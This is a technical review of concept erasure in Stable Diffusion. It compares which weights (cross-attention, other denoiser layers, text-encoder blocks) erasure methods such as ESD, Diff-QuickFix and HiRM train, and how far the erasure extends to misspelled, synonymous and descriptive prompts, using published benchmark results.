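# How the fine-tuned component affects whether concept erasure extends to unseen prompts

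## How a prompt shapes an image, and where erasure can change the model

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops drawing one chosen thing, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character or a landmark. It is usually tested on Stable Diffusion, an open model that turns written prompts into pictures. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone with the code can switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers instead trained a new model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Erasure takes far less computing time because it fine-tunes some of the weights of a finished model. The method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) takes about five minutes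 per concept.

The target concept is the one to remove. Some methods also specify an anchor concept, which the edited model should draw in its place. In one of Kumari and colleagues' examples, the target concept is "Grumpy Cat", a cat famous on the internet for her permanent frown, and the anchor concept is "cat".

Erasure training normally refers to the target concept by name, but users also misspell the name, use a nickname or describe what they want. Whether the erasure extends to those wordings may depend partly on which weights the training changed. Different weights receive different inputs, so this section follows one prompt, "a photo of Grumpy Cat", through Stable Diffusion 1.4.

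### From the prompt to the picture

The model consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match captions with images. The text encoder has about 123 million parameters and the denoiser has roughly 860 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

CLIP first lower-cases the prompt and splits it into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. It then adds a start marker and an end marker and caps the sequence at 77 positions, as *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) describes. Common words tend to stay whole, while rare and misspelled words split into several pieces. Each piece has a number that identifies its row in a table of learned vectors, called token embeddings. The embedding for "cat" is the same in every prompt.

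CLIP then adds a position code to each vector and passes the sequence through a stack of transformer layers. *TuneVLSeg* (2024) writes each step as W_(i+1) = L_(i+1)(W_i), meaning that layer i+1 takes all the vectors from the layer below and outputs a new set. Because the layers mix information across words, the final vector at the position of "cat" also carries information from "grumpy". CLIP itself condenses the sentence into the single vector at the end marker, but Stable Diffusion passes the whole sequence of vectors to the denoiser.

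The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. It works on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. Generation starts with random numbers in this grid. At each of about 50 steps, the U-Net predicts the noise in the current grid, and the sampling procedure removes part of that noise. After the last step, the decoder expands the grid into an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

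Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which sit at three of its resolution levels. The formula goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper that introduced the architecture. Let e be a text vector from the encoder and h the image features at one grid position. Each cross-attention layer has its own learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V and computes a query, a key and a value:

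Q = W_Q h, K = W_K e, V = W_V e

output = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores between a query and all the keys into weights that add up to one. A grid position where a cat's face is forming might produce a query that closely matches the key at "cat", so that the position receives mostly the value at "cat". A word's key therefore determines where in the image the word has an effect, and its value determines what it contributes there.

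No other part of the U-Net uses the text vectors directly. Self-attention layers let each grid position draw on other positions in the same picture, and convolutions combine neighbouring positions. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that the time step, which indicates how noisy the grid is, enters separately from the text, through the residual blocks that hold the convolutions. However, once the first cross-attention layer has added its output to the image features, every later layer works on features that the prompt has already shaped.

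One more step matters for erasure. At each denoising step Stable Diffusion runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. Write ε(x_t, c, t) for the noise that the U-Net predicts in the noisy image x_t at time step t under prompt c, and ε(x_t, t) for its prediction under the empty prompt. The sampler then uses

ε(x_t, t) + α [ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)]

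with a guidance scale α above 1, often 7.5. The bracket is what the prompt adds to the prediction. This technique, classifier-free guidance, pushes the picture towards the prompt, and one of the two erasure objectives below runs it in reverse.

### Where training can change the weights

The path offers five places to intervene, or update sites.

| Update site | What these weights take in | What an edit there changes |
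|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | The numbers of the word pieces | The starting vectors of pieces that occur in the training prompts |
| Text-encoder layers | The vectors of the whole prompt | The text vectors that the denoiser reads |
| Cross-attention projections | Text vectors for keys and values, image features for queries | How the denoiser reads text |
| Non-cross-attention weights | Image features and the time step | How the denoiser builds a picture, whatever the prompt |
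| Whole denoiser | Everything that reaches the U-Net | Both the reading and the building |

Kumari and colleagues tried three of the five with the same training method: the token embeddings, the key and value projections, and all U-Net weights. HiRM, the method in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), changes only the first block of the text encoder. Cross-attention remains a popular choice. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), for example, fine-tunes individual cross-attention blocks.

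The way the model processes a prompt limits how far an edit at each site can extend to other prompts. The limit is strictest for token embeddings, because a row in the table receives a training signal only if its word piece occurs in a training prompt. A nickname made of other pieces therefore uses rows that training left unchanged, apart from those for the start and end markers, which every prompt shares.

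Cross-attention projections behave differently, because the same W_K and W_V multiply every text vector in every prompt. Some linear algebra shows what follows. The gradient of a training loss with respect to W_K is a sum of terms g eᵀ, one for each text vector e in the training prompts, where g is the error signal at the corresponding key. After plain gradient descent the total change in the matrix has the form ΔW = Σ g_i e_iᵀ. Take a text vector e′ from a prompt that the training never used. Its key shifts by

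ΔW e′ = Σ g_i (e_i · e′)

so the size of the shift depends on how far e′ overlaps with the vectors that the training did use. The text encoder, which stays fixed in such an edit, decides how much overlap "Grumpy Cat" has with a paraphrase. (The usual optimizer, Adam, rescales each entry of the gradient, so the formula holds only roughly in practice.)

Some methods compute the new matrix at this site directly instead of using gradient descent. Unified Concept Editing, which *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on, solves for a matrix W that maps the target concept's text vector to the old matrix's output for the replacement concept, while keeping the outputs for a list of protected concepts close to their old values. The new matrix again applies to all text, but the calculation only takes into account the wordings on the target and protected lists.

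Overlap between text vectors does not enter the calculation for the non-cross-attention weights. A changed convolution acts on image features under any prompt, so the same change affects an unseen prompt that leads to similar features.

Much of the literature refers to this contrast as ESD-x and ESD-u, after two variants of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from Gandikota and colleagues. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u fine-tunes only the weights outside them. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x when erasure should stay tied to a name and ESD-u when it should not depend on the prompt's wording.

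ESD-u fine-tunes only part of the denoiser. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues describe its scope as "all layers except cross-attentions". In Dexter's *train-esd-class.py*, a third-party copy of the ESD training script, the ESD-u option skips those layers as well as the time-step embedding and the final output layers. A separate option called "full" trains every U-Net weight.

Later papers often blur the differences between ESD's variants. The HiRM paper describes ESD as "U-Net fine-tuning", which fits ESD-x, ESD-u and the full option equally well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) states that ESD modifies "either cross-attention or non-attention modules", but the script for ESD-u also trains the self-attention layers. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) sorts methods by text encoder,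 cross-attention and U-Net, with no separate category for U-Net edits that leave cross-attention unchanged.

ESD-u cannot lower the loss by changing how the model reads the name, so it has to change how the model draws. Whole-denoiser fine-tuning can change either, and may well change whichever is easier, which could be how the model reads the name. A result for ESD-u, including any claim about where in the model erasure happens, therefore needs to be tested before it is applied to whole-denoiser fine-tuning.

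"Cross-attention fine-tuning" is also ambiguous, though less seriously. Kumari and colleagues train only the key and value projections, while the ESD script trains every parameter in the cross-attention layers, including the query projections, which take image features as input.

### Two ways to train the edit

An update site is the set of weights that fine-tuning can change, and the objective defines the target of that change. Most comparisons between sites use one of two objectives.

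ESD uses negative guidance. Gandikota and colleagues start from a condition on pictures. Let P_orig(x) be the probability that the original model produces image x, and P_orig(c | x) the probability that the concept c describes that image. The edited model should satisfy

P_edit(x) ∝ P_orig(x) / P_orig(c | x)^η

The better an image fits the concept, the rarer it should become, and the exponent η sets the strength. Bayes' rule replaces P(c | x) with P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives a condition on the slopes of log-probability, and a diffusion model's noise prediction is such a slope, up to sign and scale. The result is a target for the edited model:

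ε_edit(x_t, c, t) ← ε_orig(x_t, t) − η [ε_orig(x_t, c, t) − ε_orig(x_t, t)]

The bracketed term is the same as in classifier-free guidance, but here it is subtracted instead of added. At the default η = 1, the target is 2ε_orig(x_t, t) − ε_orig(x_t, c, t), which is the original model's prediction for the concept reflected through its prediction for an empty prompt.

In each training step, the edited model starts from noise and denoises it under the prompt c up to a randomly chosen time step, which gives x_t. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in x_t twice, with c and with the empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. The edited model then predicts the noise under c, and the optimizer adjusts the chosen weights to shrink the squared difference between this prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one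 image per step. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses the same objective but prepares the noisy image differently.

The first formula covers all the images that the edited model produces and has no prompt on its left-hand side, while the second constrains the model's prediction only under c. In the original experiments, c was the artist's name, the class name of an object or the single word "nudity". The loss has no term for other wordings of the concept, and none to protect concepts that should survive.

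Kumari and colleagues match the target prompt to an anchor prompt instead. Let c be a target prompt such as "photo of a Grumpy Cat" and a the corresponding anchor prompt, "photo of a cat". The loss is

L = E[ w_t ‖ sg(ε_edit(x_t, a, t)) − ε_edit(x_t, c, t) ‖ ]

Here x_t is a picture that the original model generated from the anchor prompt, with noise added to the level of time step t. The factor w_t weights the time steps, and E is the average over pictures, prompts, noise and time steps. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the optimizer treat the anchor prediction as fixed, so training pushes the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards the one for "cat" rather than the reverse.

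The loss is meant to make the edited model's images for c follow the distribution of the original model's images for a. Kumari and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. Each denoising step is a normal distribution with fixed variance, so the divergence reduces to a difference between two noise predictions. Strictly, the anchor prediction should come from the frozen original model, but to save memory they take it from the model being trained, assuming that its behaviour on plain cats barely changes. They also add an ordinary training loss on the anchor pictures, because "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat" and editing one could degrade the other.

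They had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat" and used the original model to generate 1,000 images from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions to make the target prompts. For painters, they added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" to captions about painting. These prompts are much more varied than the single name used in ESD, but every target prompt for Grumpy Cat still contains "Grumpy Cat".

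The two methods also train on different images. ESD uses half-finished images that the edited model generates from the concept's name, and these should show less and less of the concept as the erasure takes hold. The anchor-matching loss uses pictures of ordinary cats and needs none of Grumpy Cat. In both methods, only the prompt text c specifies what to remove. Wordings outside the training prompts are affected only by spillover, through weights or image features they share with those prompts.

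### Four kinds of unseen prompt

Ordinary wordings can depart from the training prompts in four ways, and each departure shows up at a different point on the path.

- A misspelling, such as "a photo of Grumpy Catt". The word pieces may change, and with them the token embeddings, although the text encoder may still produce vectors close to those of the correct spelling.
- A synonym, such as "a photo of Tardar Sauce", which was the cat's real name. It shares no word with the usual name, so any connection between the two has to come from what the text encoder or the denoiser learned in the original training.
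- A description, such as "the frowning blue-eyed cat from the internet memes". It evokes the target concept without naming it, and it can include the anchor word.
- A new composition, such as "Grumpy Cat steering a sailing boat at sunset". The name and its token embeddings are intact. Its neighbours are new, though, and since the encoder mixes words, the vectors that reach cross-attention differ from those in training.

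A new composition is still a named prompt because it contains the concept's usual name, whereas a descriptive prompt omits it. The boundary between synonym and description is not sharp. Gandikota and colleagues list both "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris" as paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, but the first works as a nickname, and the second could equally describe Notre-Dame. Prompts that an attacker optimizes to bring a concept back are a separate problem, since they need not resemble anything a person would write.

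A model has lost a concept if none of the ordinary wordings that used to produce it still do. If "Grumpy Cat" now produces an ordinary cat but the description still produces the famous frown, training has only broken the name's mapping. Published definitions do not always distinguish these outcomes. Kim and Qi consider erasure successful if the edited model, given a prompt "that includes the concept to be erased", produces no image typical of that concept. If "includes" means that the name appears, a model with only a broken mapping meets this definition, but if it means that the prompt evokes the concept in any way, all four kinds of prompt count. Their example, "A painting in the style of [artist]", suggests the narrower reading.

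Real edits fall somewhere between these two outcomes, and locating them takes two controls. The first is the original model's output for the same prompt. If Stable Diffusion already draws a bottle of sauce for "Tardar Sauce", as it may, then a bottle from the edited model is not evidence of erasure. The second is retention, or how well the edited model still draws what it was supposed to keep. Kumari and colleagues check Persian, Himalayan, British Shorthair and Scottish Fold cats after they remove Grumpy Cat. Without this check, a model that could no longer draw any cat would get a perfect score on all four kinds of prompt.

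## The view that cross-attention holds the name and the other denoiser layers hold the look

Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for some concepts and ESD-u for others because they think cross-attention and the denoiser's other layers play different roles. They describe cross-attention as a gateway to the prompt, whose contribution depends on the words used. They argue that the other layers help draw a concept even if the prompt never mentions it. If they are right, erasing a concept by editing cross-attention should stop working when users avoid its name, while editing the other layers should still work.

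### The argument from two car pictures

The evidence for this division comes from two similar pictures of cars that Stable Diffusion generated, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Gandikota and colleagues mapped how much the first attention modules in one late block of the U-Net contributed at each position. Self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures, while cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word.

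Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for erasing artists' styles. People usually request a style by the artist's name, and a good edit should leave other artists alone. When the researchers erased "Van Gogh" with ESD-x, his style disappeared from images prompted with his name, and other styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles. For nudity, they recommend the broader erasure of ESD-u, because the model can produce nudity from prompts that never use the word.

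They also had 13 people rate, from one to five, how likely a picture was to be a given artist's real work. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and pictures from ESD-x models averaged 1.12. But every prompt contained the artist's name, so the study supports ESD-x only for such prompts.

Two heatmaps from one block are weak evidence that cross-attention generally holds the name and the other layers hold the look. They show which layers contributed while the model drew a car, but an erasure might still work by changing other layers. When a prompt without the word "car" still produces a car, the most likely cause is another word in it, which also enters through cross-attention. An edit to cross-attention could remove that car too, if it covers the other word.

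### How far a cross-attention edit reaches

For the closed-form edits, a short calculation shows how far the change extends. Take the loss of Unified Concept Editing as *Empty SPACE* gives it, drop the list of protected concepts and keep a single target vector c. Let W be the original key or value matrix, W′ the edited one and v* the desired output, which is the original matrix's output for the replacement concept. The edit minimizes

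‖W′c − v*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where λ sets the penalty for changing the matrix. Write Δ for W′ − W. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(c cᵀ + λI) = (v* − Wc)cᵀ, and therefore

Δ = (v* − Wc) cᵀ / (c·c + λ)

A text vector c′ from some other prompt then shifts by

Δc′ = (v* − Wc) (c·c′) / (c·c + λ)

The first factor is the intended shift, which is the same for every prompt. The wording only determines what fraction of that shift applies. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property. A closed-form edit for one target token has rank at most one, so a new text vector activates it only through that vector's component along a single direction.

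If all text vectors have length one and λ is 0.1, the target gets 1/1.1, or 91%, of the intended shift. A wording whose cosine similarity to the target is 0.8 gets 73%, and one at 0.2 gets 18%. Raising λ to 1 lowers these shares to 50%, 40% and 10%, so a larger penalty weakens the edit by the same factor for every wording.

As with gradient descent, the shift shrinks as the text vectors diverge, but perhaps too gradually to separate the concepts to erase from those to keep. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports CLIP similarities between "nudity" and various body parts, including 0.656 for "female breast" and 0.612 for "feet". With λ at 0.1, the formula gives these 60% and 56% of the intended shift. These percentages are only indicative, because the similarities probably compare whole phrases, whereas cross-attention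 reads a separate vector for each word piece.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. One is the list of protected concepts. If their vectors are c_j, with weight λ₁, the fraction (c·c′)/(c·c + λ) becomes

cᵀ M⁻¹ c′, with M = c cᵀ + λ₁ Σ c_j c_jᵀ + λI

The inverse of M gives less weight to any direction that the protected concepts occupy. Suppose someone erases "Grumpy Cat" and protects "cat". The description "the frowning blue-eyed cat" overlaps with the target partly because both are about a cat, and the lower weight removes much of that overlap. Protecting neighbouring concepts therefore tends to weaken the edit's effect on paraphrases.

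The formula also treats the target as one vector, although the target's meaning spreads across the prompt. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the text vector at "puppy" with the one at the end marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. An edit that redirects only the name's vector can therefore leave enough information in the neighbouring vectors to produce the concept.

Finally, Δc′ is a shift in one key or value, and several steps separate it from the generated image. Many layers change at once, and the softmax can turn a small change in a key into a large or negligible change in attention. ESD-x also differs in using gradient descent and learning from every position of the training prompt. The percentages therefore illustrate how an edit spreads through text vectors but do not predict ESD-x's results.

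### What an edit to the other layers acts on

Similar algebra holds outside cross-attention, with image features in place of text vectors. If training changes a layer's weights on a picture with features h, the change in the layer's output on a new picture with features h′ grows with the overlap h·h′. A prompt that never mentions Van Gogh but produces swirling brushwork should give a large overlap. That would explain why ESD-u altered the styles of other artists in Gandikota and colleagues' pictures.

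The prompt's wording still matters indirectly. ESD-u trains under a single prompt, such as "nudity", so the image features already carry information from that word. The edit may come to depend partly on that information, in which case it would also weaken under other wordings, though probably less than an edit to cross-attention would.

Changing the other denoiser layers doesn't guarantee that the look disappears, either. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "church" with ESD-u, an image classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of the pictures prompted with the exact class name, down from 73.8% before. The edit mostly removed distinctive details such as crosses but left the buildings in the pictures.

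### Results on prompts that leave the word out

The evidence for this view comes from early results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly on a benchmark called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which has 4,703 prompts in seven categories. Gandikota and colleagues write in their main text that many of these prompts contain no explicit terms, but in an appendix caption they describe all of them that way.

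They trained models to erase "nudity" and measured how often a combined classifier flagged the pictures. The table gives the flagged share for the original model and for both edits at guidance strength η = 3.

| I2P category | Original model | ESD-x-3 | ESD-u-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
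| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

In the sexual category, ESD-x reduced the number of flagged pictures by about a third and ESD-u by about two thirds. Even with η = 1, ESD-u lowered the share of flagged pictures to 0.16, which ESD-x did not match with a stronger setting.

ESD-u-3 reduced the flagged share for illegal activity by 44%, although its training prompt was "nudity", while ESD-x-3 reduced it by only 6%. Some of the larger drop may still come from removing nudity, because the classifier flags a picture if either its nudity detector or its detector for general offensive content fires, and some pictures in the non-sexual categories may show nudity. But the size of the drop suggests that ESD-u changed more than nudity, and this broader change may also explain some of its lead in the sexual category.

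Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison with the nudity detector alone, which gives each exposed body part a confidence score. A higher threshold therefore counts only the clearer cases. Their table reports the percentage of the 4,703 pictures with at least one detection. The last column shows results for their own method, which searches for the concepts that the erasure disturbs most and protects them during training.

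| Threshold | No edit | ESD-x | ESD-u | Bui and colleagues' method, non-cross-attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.69 | 10.25 | 5.32 | 3.64 |
| 0.5 | 10.91 | 5.83 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 0.7 | 5.46 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.02 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

ESD-x leaves about twice as many detections as ESD-u at the lowest threshold and about three times as many at the highest. The ordering does not depend on the threshold, although at 0.8 the comparison is between roughly 32 pictures and 11. Bui and colleagues write that their method shows the same advantage for non-cross-attention weights, but the table includes no cross-attention version of it, so it compares the two sites only under ESD's objective.

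ESD-x still removes less nudity than ESD-u when both are trained on more words. Lu, Wang and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" together, then counted exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts. The count fell from 743 to 315 with ESD-x and to 123 with ESD-u.

A cross-attention edit can have a large effect on prompts that don't name the concept. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) generated 5,000 pictures from prompts that consist of a country's name and the word "body", such as "japan body". None of these prompts mentions nudity, yet the detector classed 74.2% of the original model's pictures as unsafe. ESD-x-3 reduced this to 14.3% and ESD-u-3 to 4.4%. ESD-u did better, as on I2P, but here the cross-attention edit eliminated four fifths of the unsafe pictures after training on "nudity"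 alone. Perhaps "body" lies close to "nudity" in the encoder's space, as the formula would require, or perhaps such short prompts contain little else that could lead the model to the concept.

### Whether the results support the division

If the view is right, ESD-u's advantage should be larger on prompts that omit the name. A better overall score on I2P is not enough to support the view, because a stronger edit would do better on every kind of prompt, including those with the name. The published I2P totals cannot show whether the advantage depends on the name, because they combine explicit prompts, euphemisms and scenes that only happen to produce nudity.

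ESD-u also trains far more weights than ESD-x. Bui and colleagues cite the much larger number of non-cross-attention modules as a reason for its more global effect. According to *Empty SPACE*, the key and value projections of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture as 1.4, contain 19 million parameters. That is about 2% of the denoiser. ESD-x also trains the query and output projections, but it still trains far fewer weights than ESD-u. Comparing the two methods therefore changes both the number and location of the trained weights. The objective matters as well, since Kim and colleagues found that training cross-attention was enough to erase nudity once they replaced ESD's negative guidance.

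Nudity is also an unusual test case because it is a broad concept with many everyday associations, so a result for it may not carry over to a cartoon character or a breed of dog. Lu, Wang and colleagues ran a wider test that measured names and other wordings separately. They erased each of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, and generated 200 pictures for the class name and for each of three synonyms. The table shows how often CLIP recognized the class, averaged over the ten erasures.

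| Model | Exact name (%) | Synonyms (%) | Other nine classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |

ESD-x lowered the rate for synonyms from about 84% to 32%, almost as low as for the name, which would not have happened if cross-attention held only the name. This agrees with the calculation above, in which nearby text vectors receive much of the shift. It also agrees with Gandikota and colleagues' finding that ESD-x training on paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower reduced pictures of it when prompts used its usual name.

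The results better fit a milder version of the view, in which edits to cross-attention depend more on wording than edits to the other layers do. ESD-u's lead over ESD-x grows from about 9 percentage points on exact names to about 15 on synonyms, as one would expect if this were true. The lead grows more for birds, where ESD-x left 18.6% recognition on the name and 40.6% on the synonyms, while ESD-u left 13.2% and 20.7%. For automobiles, however, ESD-x left close to 60% on both, so its weakness there had little to do with wording. ESD-u also lowered recognition of the other nine classes, and some of its success on synonyms may reflect that wider loss.

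The other half of the view, that the remaining layers hold the look, can be tested without rewording the prompt. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), a team that included two people who had worked on ESD, ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and an edited model for the rest. Across ten objects and three art styles, a classifier recognized the concept in 78.0% of the original model's pictures. When the edited models started from pure noise under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 3.6% for ESD-x and 1.0% for ESD-u. It rose to 37.8% and 32.5% when they took over after five steps, and to 54.8% and 36.9% after ten.

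The two edits thus differ little after five steps but clearly after ten. ESD-u seems to impair the model's ability to draw the concept more than ESD-x does, but much of that ability survives both edits. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues therefore class both as avoidance, meaning that the edit steers the model away from a concept it can still draw. The test may overstate how much of the ability survives, because the layout is partly in place after ten steps and an edited model might complete a church just by sharpening the existing shapes.

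## The view that erasure belongs in the text encoder

ESD-x and ESD-u change the denoiser and keep the text encoder fixed. Other researchers edit the encoder instead, because every prompt passes through it. Names, nicknames and descriptions are split into different tokens, but the denoiser receives only the vectors that the encoder makes from them. If none of those vectors represented Grumpy Cat any more, prompts would no longer produce images of her, even though the denoiser could still generate them.

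CLIP's training should also help, because it should give similar vectors to differently worded captions of the same picture. An edit that acts on this shared meaning could cover wordings absent from the erasure training. The approach also extends to newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

### Evidence from causal tracing

Experiments that trace visual attributes through the model also seem to favour the encoder. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) started from captions such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh". They added random noise to the embeddings of the words for one attribute, here "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the caption. They then copied one layer's output from an undisturbed run into the disturbed one, and called the layer causal if this made the picture match the caption again,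 as measured by CLIP.

Basu and colleagues found causal layers in many parts of the U-Net, and the locations differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, and a cross-attention layer in the middle block mattered only for actions. In the text encoder, they found a single causal layer for objects, styles, colours and actions, which was the first self-attention layer, at the last word piece of the attribute's name.

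However, the test may favour early layers. After a repair in the first of the encoder's 12 blocks, the other 11 can spread the restored information to the rest of the prompt, whereas a repair in the last block fixes only one position. The test also relies on disturbing particular words. A result about the last word piece of a name may not apply to a description such as "the frowning blue-eyed cat from the internet memes", which contains no name.

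This finding is also in tension with the argument from shared meaning. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generated images from the encoder's intermediate layers and found that early layers often act as a "bag of concepts", while relations between the concepts emerge later. Uncommon concepts also took more layers to form. If the encoder connects "Tardar Sauce" with Grumpy Cat at all, it probably does so well after the first block. An edit to the first block therefore acts before the encoder has made any such connection, whereas a cross-attention edit acts afterwards.

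Even the encoder's final output may represent paraphrases less similarly than CLIP's training suggests. That training compares only the end-marker vector with images, so two paraphrases could have similar end-marker vectors and still differ in most of what the denoiser reads.

### Three different edits to the encoder

The part of the encoder that an edit changes therefore matters. The narrowest edit changes only the token embeddings of the target's name, and a misspelled name can avoid it because it splits into other word pieces. An edit to the early layers changes weights that process every prompt, but those weights work mostly with individual words. An edit to the whole encoder also changes the later layers, which combine words into larger meanings.

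Diff-QuickFix, the method that Basu and colleagues built on their tracing result, edits one matrix in the first self-attention layer. This matrix, W_out, transforms the result of the attention step before the layer passes it on. To replace "Van Gogh" with "painting", the method minimizes

Σ ‖W k_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W_out‖²

where k_i is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last word piece of the target, and v_i is the original matrix's output for the replacement. With one pair this is the same calculation as for the closed-form cross-attention edit, so a new wording with vector k′ again receives the fraction (k·k′)/(k·k + λ) of the intended shift. But the vectors now come from a single attention step, where two names for the same cat may have little in common.

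The edit takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues found that it removed styles and objects only when they applied it to the first of the 12 layers. They took their test prompts for styles and objects from Kumari and colleagues, whose target prompts contain the concept's name.

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, got a conflicting result. They caption four photographs of the target with its name and train the text encoder to make the frozen U-Net worse at predicting the noise in them. When they trained only the first self-attention layer, the model still drew Snoopy, whether they changed W_out alone or all four matrices in the layer. Training the feed-forward networks in all the blocks removed Snoopy by the fifth pass over the photographs. Their full method, which also trains the last self-attention layer, removed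 Snoopy in fewer passes.

The two results may be compatible, since Diff-QuickFix solves for the whole replacement at once, while Fuchi and Takagi take a few small training steps, and a small change to one layer may be too weak. Still, the disagreement means causal tracing alone cannot determine which encoder weights to train.

Their method takes under ten seconds and needs no anchor concept. After they erased the Eiffel Tower, prompts with its name produced images of other towers. But the method failed on "church" and "parachute", and they suspect that "church" covers too large an area of the encoder's space. If so, the encoder's information about churches is too spread out for a small edit to remove. ESD-u, which leaves the encoder unchanged, also struggled with churches.

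### HiRM trains the first block with a loss on the last

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* tries to change the meaning represented in the text encoder's later layers by updating only early weights. The HiRM team first tested Diff-QuickFix on nudity with I2P-931, a subset of I2P, where it cut the share of flagged pictures from 24.81% to 7.09%. They then trained the first block to turn its output for the target into random vectors. This stronger variant cut the share to 0.75% but also damaged ordinary pictures. On captions of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 0.310 to 0.187.

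They attribute the damage to basic features in the first block that many concepts share. HiRM therefore bases its loss on the last block's output, though it still trains only the first block. For a target such as "Van Gogh", training works as follows.

1. The encoder processes the one-word or two-word prompt "Van Gogh". The token embeddings stay fixed.
2. The method reads the vector h_t at each position t in the last block.
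3. It compares each vector with a substitute r_t. In the variant HiRM-R, the substitutes are random directions. In HiRM-S, they are the encoder's vectors for another concept, such as "An image in photo style".
4. The error travels back through the frozen later blocks, and the optimizer changes only the first block.

The loss is the average squared distance over the T positions,

L = (1/T) Σ ‖h_t − c r_t‖²

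where c sets the length of the substitute. Nudity has no obvious replacement, so HiRM-S builds one. It takes pairs such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", works out the difference between their vectors and subtracts it from the vectors of a nudity prompt.

In an ablation with HiRM-R, the team always trained the first block but varied where they applied the loss. The table combines some of these results with those of the first experiment.

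| Edit | Flagged I2P-931 pictures | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.81% | 0.310 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 |
| First block, loss on its own feed-forward output | 0.75% | 0.187 |
| First block, loss on the last block's feed-forward output | 13.10% | 0.300 |
| First block, loss on the last block's attention output | 2.47% | 0.301 |

Moving the loss to the last block preserved most of the caption match, but the share of flagged pictures varied fivefold depending on whether the loss used that block's attention output or its feed-forward output. The same weights were trained in the last three rows, so the differences between those rows come from the objective, not from which weights were updated. The ablation did not train later blocks, so it does not show whether training them would work better.

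A loss on the last block may help with paraphrases if it changes features that several wordings share. But training can also lower this loss by changing only how the first block responds to the words "Van Gogh". In the first block, the overlap between the 50 most active neurons before and after the Van Gogh erasure fell to 0.09 for "Van Gogh" but stayed high for other styles. This selectivity preserves Monet's style, but the prompt "the painter of The Starry Night" might still produce Van Gogh's.

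For five styles, the team also tried choosing the substitute vectors with sentence templates written by GPT-5 instead of a single replacement concept. Erasure was complete for all five styles, whereas with a single replacement concept it had been complete for four and 95% for Van Gogh. The comparison cannot show whether templates help with other wordings, because the earlier results left little room for improvement and every test prompt named the style.

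### TEA makes two sets of prompts hard to tell apart

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains all the encoder's layers and keeps only the token embeddings fixed. It uses whole prompts instead of a name. For nudity, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote 50 target prompts and five anchor prompts for each, making 250 pairs. One pair matches "topless woman in garden" with "woman in floral summer dress in garden".

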